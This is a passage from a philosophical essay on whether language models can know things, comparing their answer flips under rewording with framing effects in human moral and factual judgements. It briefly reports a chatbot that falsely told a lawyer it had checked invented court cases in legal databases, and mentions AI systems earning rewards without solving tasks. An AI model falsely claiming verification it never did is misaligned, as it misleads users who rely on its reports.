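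In another respect, she is too hard on intuitions. She compares Sinnott-Armstrong's 0.45, which is a probability of error, with the 20% of people whose judgements change. Someone whose verdict depends on the frame is right in one frame and wrong in the other. If the two frames are equally common, a 20% rate of change means that only 10% of judgements are wrong because of framing. Framing alone would have to change 90% of verdicts to reach an error rate of 0.45. The total error rate could be higher than 10%, since some people will give the same wrong verdict in both frames, but framing experiments can't detect those errors.

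She also considers what happens when several frames influence a judgement at once. If each of three independent frames left a judgement unchanged 80% of the time, it would survive all three only 51% of the time, and it would survive five such frames 33% of the time. Nobody had yet studied whether frames combine like this. It was unclear, too, whether everyone is vulnerable to framing a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time. The second seems worse for those people, but better for everyone else's claim to knowledge.

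Her other defence is that most of these experiments use strange dilemmas on which people have no firm view. Outside moral psychology, framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. She therefore expects smaller effects on everyday moral questions, though she says researchers need to test this.

### Strength, size and individual changes

Framing might leave a person's verdict unchanged but make them much less sure of it. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that this alone creates a problem for moral philosophers, even if verdicts are fairly stable. Philosophers often weigh intuitions against each other and normally give more weight to stronger ones, so if framing changes an intuition's strength, it can change the result.

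Losing confidence doesn't by itself violate the safety condition. But someone whose confidence drops from 95% to 55% when the wording changes is probably close to changing their answer, and a researcher who records only yes or no will miss that.

The largest review of the evidence is *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote. It pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. It measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In experiments that showed each person one version, *d* was 0.50.

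They found signs that journals had published too many positive results. Many results were only just statistically significant, and few small studies reported small effects. When they corrected for the missing studies, *d* fell to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). They still regard framing effects as robust because the corrected figure is clearly above zero.

A rough conversion makes these numbers easier to compare with Demaree-Cotton's. Suppose people's leanings follow a bell curve and about half of people approve of an action overall. A *d* of 0.50 then corresponds to approval of about 40% in one frame and 60% in the other, a difference of 20 points. A *d* of 0.22 corresponds to about 46% and 54%, a difference of about 9 points. McDonald and colleagues say their results show that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. On this conversion, however, their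 average effect is about the same size as hers before they correct for missing studies, and about half the size of hers afterwards.

McDonald and colleagues' criticism of Demaree-Cotton's method is stronger. They object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely it is that a randomly chosen person's judgement depends on the frame, and that it hides differences between people and between types of judgement. The two reviews also cover different material. Nearly all of Demaree-Cotton's cases concern the order of scenarios. She left out the disease problem because it asks people to choose a programme, not to judge whether a choice is right. McDonald and colleagues included it, and about 85% of their effect sizes from experiments with separate groups come from the original problem or a modified version, so their average is good evidence about that problem but much weaker evidence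 about moral judgement in general.

McDonald and colleagues also found 19 articles that had given each person both versions. The pooled *d* was 0.67, but this doesn't show that the effect is larger, because the statistic works differently in such studies. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing effect this way and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgements.

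Some apparent framing effects in such studies could be ordinary response instability. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) note that researchers had paid relatively little attention to the stability of moral judgements over time.

### What expertise and reflection do

If trivial influences affected only careless or inexperienced people, experts could keep their claim to moral knowledge. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 by giving pairs of scenarios in different orders to philosophers and others. Two pairs contrasted an act with a failure to act. Demaree-Cotton reports how many people in each group rated the two as equally good or bad:

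| Group | Oxygen scenarios: act first | Oxygen scenarios: omission first | Vest scenarios: act first | Vest scenarios: omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21% | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| Academics in other fields | 18% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| Philosophers | 17% | 29% | 38% | 25% |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20% | 29% | 38% | 17% |

The ethicists' nine-point shift on the oxygen scenarios was not statistically significant, but their 21-point shift on the vest scenarios was the largest in the table. The order of the scenarios also affected philosophers more than others on one general principle. The share of philosophers who said that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. The shifts among non-academics and other academics were seven points or less. Perhaps philosophers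 are better at adjusting a principle to fit the verdicts they have just given.

In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that making people pause to reflect did not reduce the effects. Neither did familiarity with the problems, a stable earlier opinion or expertise on the issues in question. This is a problem for the rule that an error doesn't count if reflection would correct it, at least on these dilemmas, because someone may reflect carefully and still arrive at a view that depends on which scenario she saw first.

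Comparing cases side by side can change people's minds, but it doesn't always reveal which judgement was mistaken. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants in total. When people rated two actions separately, they judged directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few, but the ranking reversed when they considered both actions together. The joint judgement may be better because people have more information, but comparing the actions also draws attention to the numbers, which could mislead people in a different way.

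The same procedure should work better on factual questions. A person who names Canberra as Australia's capital under one wording and Sydney under another can often tell which is right once she sees both answers. Someone else can also check, whereas philosophers have no agreed answer to the trolley problem.

### One respondent under several rules

The replies in these debates lead to different verdicts on the same person. Suppose a woman takes a test with four options per question, where half the questions are about capital cities and half are about the federal budget. Across many fair wordings, she is right 98% of the time on capitals and 62% on the budget, or 80% overall. When she sees her own conflicting answers about a capital, she picks the right one, but she can't do this for the budget.

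| Rule | When she is right about a capital | When she is right about the budget |
|---|---|---|
| She must never be wrong in any wording | Does not know | Does not know |
| She must do better than chance | Knows | Knows |
| She may be wrong up to 20% of the time over the whole test | Knows | Knows |
| She may be wrong up to 20% of the time within each subject | Knows | Does not know |
| She may be wrong if she would correct herself on comparing her answers | Knows | Does not know |

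The table treats each rule as the only test of knowledge, though most of these philosophers would add other requirements. It also treats all capitals alike, though she might always get France's right but answer inconsistently about Australia's.

Judging subject by subject gives the most natural result, which is probably why Sosa, Alfano and Demaree-Cotton all rely on some version of it. But somebody has to decide what counts as a subject. If capitals and the budget count as one subject, she knows both, but if capitals are divided finely enough, she may no longer count as knowing Australia's. This is the generality problem again, and critics and defenders will be tempted to draw the lines differently.

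A fixed tolerance for error also ignores the stakes. McDonald and colleagues argue that the same degree of unreliability may be acceptable when errors do little harm and unacceptable when they could break up families or societies. An error rate of 2% might be fine in a pub quiz and alarming in a doctor's choice of drug. But if a standard for knowledge depends on the stakes, the woman could know a capital during the quiz and stop knowing it when somebody bets a house on her answer, although her memory and the facts are the same.

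The last rule in the table is the hardest to reconcile with the safety condition. In real life, the woman usually hears only one wording, so she never sees the conflict that would prompt her to correct herself. If that wording leads her to believe "Sydney", she has a false belief, however quickly she would have dropped it. To excuse the error, a defender has to say that she based the right answer on something like considered judgement and her hasty "Sydney" on something else. This defence covers what she knows after thinking about the question, but not the quick, unchecked answers that make up most of ordinary knowledge.

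## Are there good grounds for a different standard for models?

Any rule lenient enough to count people as knowing things, even though their answers can flip when a question is reworded, would also count models as knowing some things. Someone who wants a stricter rule for models has to point to a difference between models and people that bears on knowledge. The fact that models run on computer chips isn't enough.

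Such a difference might justify a stricter standard, or it might only justify asking for more evidence that a model meets the same one. For example, a driving examiner could reasonably give a longer test to someone who had only used a simulator, without requiring her to drive better than other candidates to pass.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a reason to ask for more evidence from models than from people. According to *Performance and Competence*, a blog post about an interview with him, he thinks we can assume that a person who performs one intellectually demanding task could perform many others, but that a machine's success is no sign of general competence. Someone who names Canberra as Australia's capital has usually also learned that the parliament meets there, whereas a model might have stored only the one fact. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien"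 Intelligences)* makes a similar point about giving AI systems tests designed for people. A system might pass by memorising answers or exploiting shortcuts, so its score may not mean what a person's score would.

These are good reasons to ask a model more questions, including reworded ones, before crediting it with knowledge. They don't show that it must get more of them right than a person would.

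### Indifference to the truth

Pritchard argues that the errors of generative AI differ in kind from those of experts. His parachute and lottery examples show only that a source can be reliable and still unsafe. To show that AI is such a source, he turns to its fabrications, such as references to publications that don't exist. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a user points out that an answer is false, the AI usually admits it at once.
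2. A confused expert wouldn't give way so readily, because she believed what she said.
3. A liar would be more likely to defend the lie.
4. So the fabrications come from neither fallibility nor deceit. They come from what the scholar Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for whether an answer is true.
5. The AI gives true answers by default because its training taught it to imitate experts, but its indifference means that it will also easily give false ones.
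6. Its answers are therefore unsafe, even if most of them are true.

Chatbots don't always give way when challenged. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) recounts the case of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. This is a single incident with an early version, but the reply looks closer to Pritchard's description of a liar than to that of an indifferent source.

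People often retract a claim immediately when they are merely mistaken. If a woman says that Australia's capital is Sydney and a friend asks whether she means Canberra, she may agree at once because the name reminds her of what she learned at school. Nobody would conclude that she doesn't care what the capital is, so a quick retraction is weak evidence of indifference.

Some human answers show little concern for truth. Survey respondents who answer within two seconds are hardly trying to be accurate, and many others guess. Pritchard could reply that he is comparing AI with experts speaking about their own field. That comparison is sensible for someone deciding whom to ask, but the parity argument is about ordinary people, whose knowledge mostly doesn't come from expertise.

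The larger difficulty is that indifference to the truth does not make a source unsafe. Elsewhere in the paper, Pritchard compares generative AI with a thermometer, which cannot believe anything either. A thermometer is indifferent to the truth, yet a good one is a safe source of information about the temperature. Conversely, an amateur historian may care deeply about getting dates right and still easily get them wrong. Safety depends on how easily the source errs, and concern for the truth is only one thing that can prevent errors.

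Magnus also thinks that chatbots cannot be concerned with truth, but he gives a more useful explanation of why they go wrong. He says a chatbot has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world. He considers the objection that researchers found an internal representation of the board in a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. He replies that this model was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes debates about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*, any of which might influence its choice of move.

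If irrelevant text can push a model from a right answer to a wrong one, its answers may well be unsafe. But irrelevant material influences people too. Repetition makes a false statement sound truer, and the order of two questions can change the answers to both. The comparison therefore depends on how often this happens, which will differ between models and between subjects.

### Whose knowledge is at stake?

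Pritchard's paper is about what users can learn by trusting generative AI. He concludes that someone whose only basis for a belief is that an AI said so doesn't know it. That leaves open whether the AI knows it, because either a source or its users can know something the other doesn't.

Suppose a man knows where the station is but often misdirects tourists for fun. A tourist who happens to get the truth from him doesn't know the way, because the man could easily have lied. An example that Pritchard borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggests that the opposite can also happen. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. She doesn't know that evolution happened, since she doesn't believe it. Pritchard accepts that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, although he thinks they would rightly feel betrayed if they found out that she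 doesn't believe it.

He does argue that the AI itself knows nothing, because it doesn't understand the language it produces and so cannot believe what it says. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree. If he is right, models would know nothing even if their answers never flipped. But his evidence about users doesn't settle what models know if he is wrong.

Even the conclusion about users depends on how broadly he describes their basis. He says that someone can learn a lottery result from a respected newspaper because such papers go to great lengths to print *lottery results* correctly. That description covers only one kind of report from one kind of paper, whereas for AI he considers its answers as a whole. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about one capital city in 10,000 and one legal citation in five. The citation errors undermine what a user learned about the capital of France if her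 basis is "the chatbot said so", but not if it is "the chatbot said so about a capital city". An equally broad basis for human testimony, "a person told me", would also undermine what we learn from people, since some people make things up.

Users can also improve the basis for their beliefs. Pritchard thinks that someone who is alert to fabrications and checks the AI's answers can end up with a safe belief. He limits his conclusions to current generative AI and says that developers could make a later version trustworthy as a tool if they solved the problems that make it unsafe.

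### Competence, performance and the ideal person

Another possible ground is that a flip shows a missing ability in a model but only a lapse in a person. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how the verb works.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, thinks researchers should apply this distinction to machines as well. He draws on studies of infants and animals, where it has sometimes revealed a hidden ability and sometimes confirmed that an ability was missing. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air, as if surprised. They seem to know about gravity but lack control of their hands. A chimpanzee,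 on the other hand, might fail to speak English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. Even with that obstacle removed, he learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He writes mainly about vision, where changes too small for people to see can make a computer label a picture wrongly. Pritchard takes such errors as proof that AI doesn't really see what is in an image. Firestone points out that people and machines don't receive the same picture, because human vision is sharp and colourful at the centre and blurred at the edges. Machines also often have to choose from a fixed list of labels,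 while people can say what they like.

Reworded questions need similar care. People can read a sentence with the middle letters of each word scrambled, but models changed their answers when questions were spelled this way. A scrambled question may be harder for a model to read than for a person, in which case the fair human comparison might be a question shouted across a noisy room. If a man misheard someone asking for his postcode, his wrong answer wouldn't show that he didn't know it.

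In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) raises another problem, anthropofabulation, his term for the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Critics complain that neural networks are brittle, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they find ways to earn rewards without solving the real problem. Buckner replies that human minds have many of the same faults when researchers examine them as critically. He doesn't discuss language in the paper, but he expects the same biases to appear there.

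*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how far people can be from the ideal. The researchers gave 117 people questions from nine tests for AI, on topics such as irony, social situations and moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly less than chance. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially unsupportive, but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

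In that example the official answer looks worse than the answers people gave. Ying and colleagues chose subjective tasks on purpose, so their average doesn't mean that people are wrong 30% of the time. It does show that a researcher who takes the official answers as the human standard will be comparing models with imagined people who always give those answers. Contrasting a model's flips with an imagined person who never wavers is the same mistake.

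Ying and colleagues also distinguish *human-level* performance, getting as many answers right as people do, from *human-like* performance, which includes making similar errors. Only accuracy matters for the safety condition, because a false belief counts against knowledge whether or not a person would have made the same error. Strange errors are a greater nuisance to users, who may not know to look for them, but that affects whether to rely on the answers rather than whether the model has knowledge.

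### When can a model's flip be excused?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, object that researchers apply the competence–performance distinction to models in only one direction. Researchers readily discount a model's success, as they would a cheating student's, but rarely excuse its failure the way they would excuse an anxious student's. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that linguists have also used the distinction to dismiss what language models could contribute to their field, a dismissal he thinks may be premature.

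Millière and Rathkopf describe three obstacles that can hide a model's ability, and each has a counterpart in people or other animals:

| Obstacle | In a person | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| The test also requires some unrelated ability | A student who knows the answer is too nervous to write it down | A model favours the grammatical sentence in its probabilities but picks the wrong one when asked to judge |
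| The respondent has too little time or space to work | Someone can do a sum on paper but not in their head | A model gives a wrong answer at once and a right one after further computation |
| Another process interferes | A bilingual child comes up with a word from the other language | Memorised examples disrupt a general method that the model has also learned |

In one example of limited computation, a model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." After a few steps of computation the model preferred "jars", but after more steps it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The early error therefore didn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

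Unequal test conditions can also create a false difference between people and models. In one study, people beat models at keeping track of grammar in complicated nested sentences. The people had instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

This list could excuse almost anything unless someone has evidence that the obstacle caused the error. Giving GPT-4.1 a clearer question or more time, for example, should then restore the right answer. Longer reasoning reduced one model's flips on popular misconceptions but increased them on obscure facts, so lack of computation is a poor excuse for flips on obscure facts. Under another test, proposed by Millière and Rathkopf, an error doesn't count against an ability if it comes from parts of the system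 that play no role in the system's successes. They say the most direct way to find out is to look inside the model.

Their test helps somewhat with the old problem of how finely to divide the bases of a belief. Suppose one mechanism in a model retrieves stored facts about countries and another links the words "Australian city" with Sydney. If only the second mechanism produced the wrong answer, the model reached that answer on a different basis, and the error need not make its right answer unsafe. If the retrieval mechanism produced "Sydney", the error can't be excused this way. Researchers can switch off parts of a model to check this, which they can't do to a person. The evidence for excusing people's flips is therefore usually weaker than the evidence we could have for excusing models' flips.

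But the excuse has a limit, for people and models alike. If an accident of wording decides which mechanism answers, the respondent is like someone who tosses a coin to decide which sum to believe. Even if the mechanism that produced the answer is sound, it was selected by luck. Showing that a model *could* answer correctly under ideal conditions shows that it has the information, but doesn't rule out that it could easily have believed something false.

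Millière and Rathkopf argue that we can start the search for competence in models with human abilities without requiring every ability to look human. They are replying to the possible objection that a model must work as people do before we credit it with competence, because humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language. A model can add if it gets correct sums by a general method, even one that no person uses, but not if it looks up memorised sums. Similarly, a strange method of recalling a capital city doesn't count against a model's knowing it, provided that the method doesn't easily lead to false answers.

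### What happens after a flip?

People can remember what they said before, notice that two answers conflict and correct one of them. If models can't, that might be a reason to judge them more harshly for changing their answers when a question is reworded.

A language model on its own has no memory of earlier conversations. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that can take actions, call models "memory-less functions". They describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", software that assembles its prompts, calls other tools and keeps track of its state. So whether a chatbot has access to its earlier answers depends on what that software passes to it. It normally receives everything said so far in the current conversation, but may receive nothing from previous ones.

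Memory makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Suppose a woman and a model each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly when they first hear it. The woman remembers her answer and repeats it, while the model starts afresh each time. After five wordings, she has an 80% chance of having been right every time, and the model has a 33% chance. Yet each has a 20% chance of being wrong on any one occasion. Even if her first answer was right, she could easily have got it wrong and then repeated the error for the other four wordings.

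People also remember less than this suggests, since respondents to a survey like Jenke and King's didn't mention seeing the same question twice.

Access to earlier text can also do harm. Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use, and the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he asked about a related, better-known argument first, it produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. An earlier survey question may similarly change people's answers by raising considerations they would not otherwise have thought of, but the chatbot's later answer was clearly worse.

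Fierro and colleagues give a small example of a contradiction in the answers of Llama 3, a model from Meta. It answered yes when asked whether platypuses are mammals and yes when asked whether they lay eggs, but no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. If platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, platypuses can't be mammals. On a definition of knowledge that requires a person's beliefs to fit together logically, Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

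Many people would give the same three answers. Asked whether mammals lay eggs, they would say no because mammals in general don't, and they would not think the platypus proved them wrong. If reading the question as one about mammals in general excuses them, it should excuse the model too. Fierro and colleagues note that the model does know that platypuses are mammals on a looser definition, which requires only that a belief usually leads to correct predictions. Another definition requires a justification, and when they asked the model for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals and explained that the platypus is an exception in some respects. They accept this as enough.

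Engineers can add software that checks a model's answers for contradictions. Fierro and colleagues describe a "belief bank", built by Nora Kassner and others in 2021, which stores a model's answers, finds the most consistent combination of them and feeds its earlier answers back to the model. People have no such device and often don't notice that their opinions conflict. James Prothro and Charles Grigg found in 1960 that many Americans supported tolerance in principle but not in particular cases. This looks like a difference of degree, and a future system might well catch more contradictions than people do.

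Saying "I don't know" has a more direct effect on knowledge, because having no belief doesn't violate the safety condition. Fingerprint examiners who changed a correct decision mostly switched to "no conclusion". Rewording seems to have moved GPT-4o in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 moved the other way when it paraphrased questions for itself, but results from these older models are weak evidence about current ones. A system that declines to answer when its answer is fragile will do better by the standard that applies to everyone, and doesn't need a separate one.

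Self-correction is the hardest to judge, because a respondent who gives way to every challenge will correct all its errors and abandon all its right answers. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are right. A user challenges every one, and the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one 90% of the time and from a right answer to a wrong one only 10% of the time. It corrects nine errors and loses nine right answers, so it still has 90 right. We can therefore learn little from Pritchard's observation that AI usually concedes its errors unless we also know how often it concedes when it was right. People also abandon right answers, as Asch's participants did when they went along with a group that was plainly wrong, and they sometimes defend wrong ones, as Studdiford and Lupyan's participants did.

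No study seems to measure all this in the same way for people and current models. Even if people proved much better at correcting their flips, the correction would come after the false belief. A theory could require knowers to be able to correct themselves, as some rules for judging human inconsistency do, but people who keep conflicting answers without noticing would then fail that requirement too.

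### One model, millions of users

A popular model answers far more people than any individual does. If 10 million people ask it a question and one in 1,000 uses a wording that it gets wrong, 10,000 people receive a false answer. A person with the same weakness who is asked the question ten times in their life has about a 99% chance of never giving the false answer.

This makes the model's weakness far more harmful, but it doesn't obviously bear on what the model knows. A history teacher who knows when a treaty was signed might teach the date to 30 pupils, then give the same lesson on television to three million people. She should check her notes more carefully before the broadcast, but it would be odd to say that she no longer knew the date. If knowledge required a higher standard for a larger audience, a model could lose knowledge just by gaining users.

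Some philosophers think that knowledge depends on what is at stake, and they could accept this result. But their rule would apply to the teacher on television and not to a model with one user, so it would give no reason to treat models differently from people.

The role of models matters more for whether to rely on their answers. Magnus argues that chatbots undermine, at least in part, five ways in which people decide whether to believe something they read online. For example, people can ask whether the source has authority, but Magnus thinks a chatbot isn't the kind of thing that could have it. They can look for the style of an expert, but chatbots imitate that style whether or not the content is right. They can check whether a claim is plausible, but this only helps them reject absurd answers, because a chatbot may present a guess and a well-established fact in the same way. They can test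 the source on something they already know, but a chatbot's accuracy on one topic is little evidence of its accuracy on the next, as the James–Rudner–Douglas example shows.

Magnus's last method is to consult several sources and believe what more than one of them says. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If a user asks a chatbot with the same accuracy five times, and its answers all draw on the same training text and so are right or wrong together, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Magnus says that asking the same chatbot repeatedly, or even asking several chatbots, leaves a user little better off than asking once. The results for GPT-4.1 fit this. When Faghih and colleagues replaced its verdict on the original wording with its most common verdict across wordings, its score on obscure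 facts hardly changed.

Answers that change with the wording help the user a little here. If a chatbot says Australia's capital is "Canberra" under one wording and "Sydney" under another, the user has a reason to check. When a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, users get no such signal and may confirm one another's mistake.

A company can also change its chatbot between one conversation and the next, so a user's past experience may not apply to the version she is using today. For this reason Magnus doubts that a single figure for a chatbot's reliability would mean much. People change too, but not through sudden updates made by someone else.

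Some of Magnus's objections apply less to newer systems. ChatGPT could not look up the lawyers' court cases, but the software around a current model can let it search a database. A user can then check the source the system found, which is the independent support that Pritchard recommends. Magnus says his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can never be trusted. He also notes that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because its editors made it harder to introduce false information, and he is unsure what the equivalent would be for chatbots.

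All of this could justify holding a widely used model to a higher standard before relying on it, just as airlines inspect a part used in every aircraft more carefully than a part used in one. But a model may know something even when its users have good reason not to rely on it. A company might reasonably withdraw a model that gives 10,000 people the wrong capital, even if the model counts as knowing the right one under a graded standard.

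### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things and whether one definition of knowledge should apply to everyone. The answers below leave out people who were undecided:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Should knowledge have a different definition for humans and non-humans? | 33% yes, 30% no | 44% yes, 34% no |
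| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could language models know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Neither group has a clear view on whether to use one definition. Among about 53 philosophers, a gap of three percentage points is one or two people, and among about 38 computer scientists, a gap of ten points is about four. The groups differ much more on whether models know things now. Philosophers were also more likely than computer scientists to deny that anything non-human can know (22% against 7%), so some of their doubts don't depend on how language models work.

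The groups also preferred different definitions. About half the philosophers rejected the idea that knowledge is simply true belief, while about half the computer scientists accepted it. Most people in both groups liked a definition based on intellectual virtue. Fierro and colleagues didn't offer the safety condition, which requires that a known belief could not easily have been false. Although 84% of the philosophers rejected a version of Williamson's view that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts, that doesn't show whether they accept the safety condition.

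Wording may have affected these answers as well. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in one definition misled some respondents. The researchers deliberately left "non-human entities" vague, so one person may have been thinking of dogs and another of databases. They asked their questions in 2024, and opinions about what models know "now" may have changed as models have improved.

Some of the 44% of computer scientists who wanted a different definition for non-humans may have wanted a looser one, under which a model could know a fact just by storing it and producing it when asked. The question doesn't separate them from those who wanted a stricter definition, and only a stricter one would support the view that flips rule out knowledge in models but not in people.
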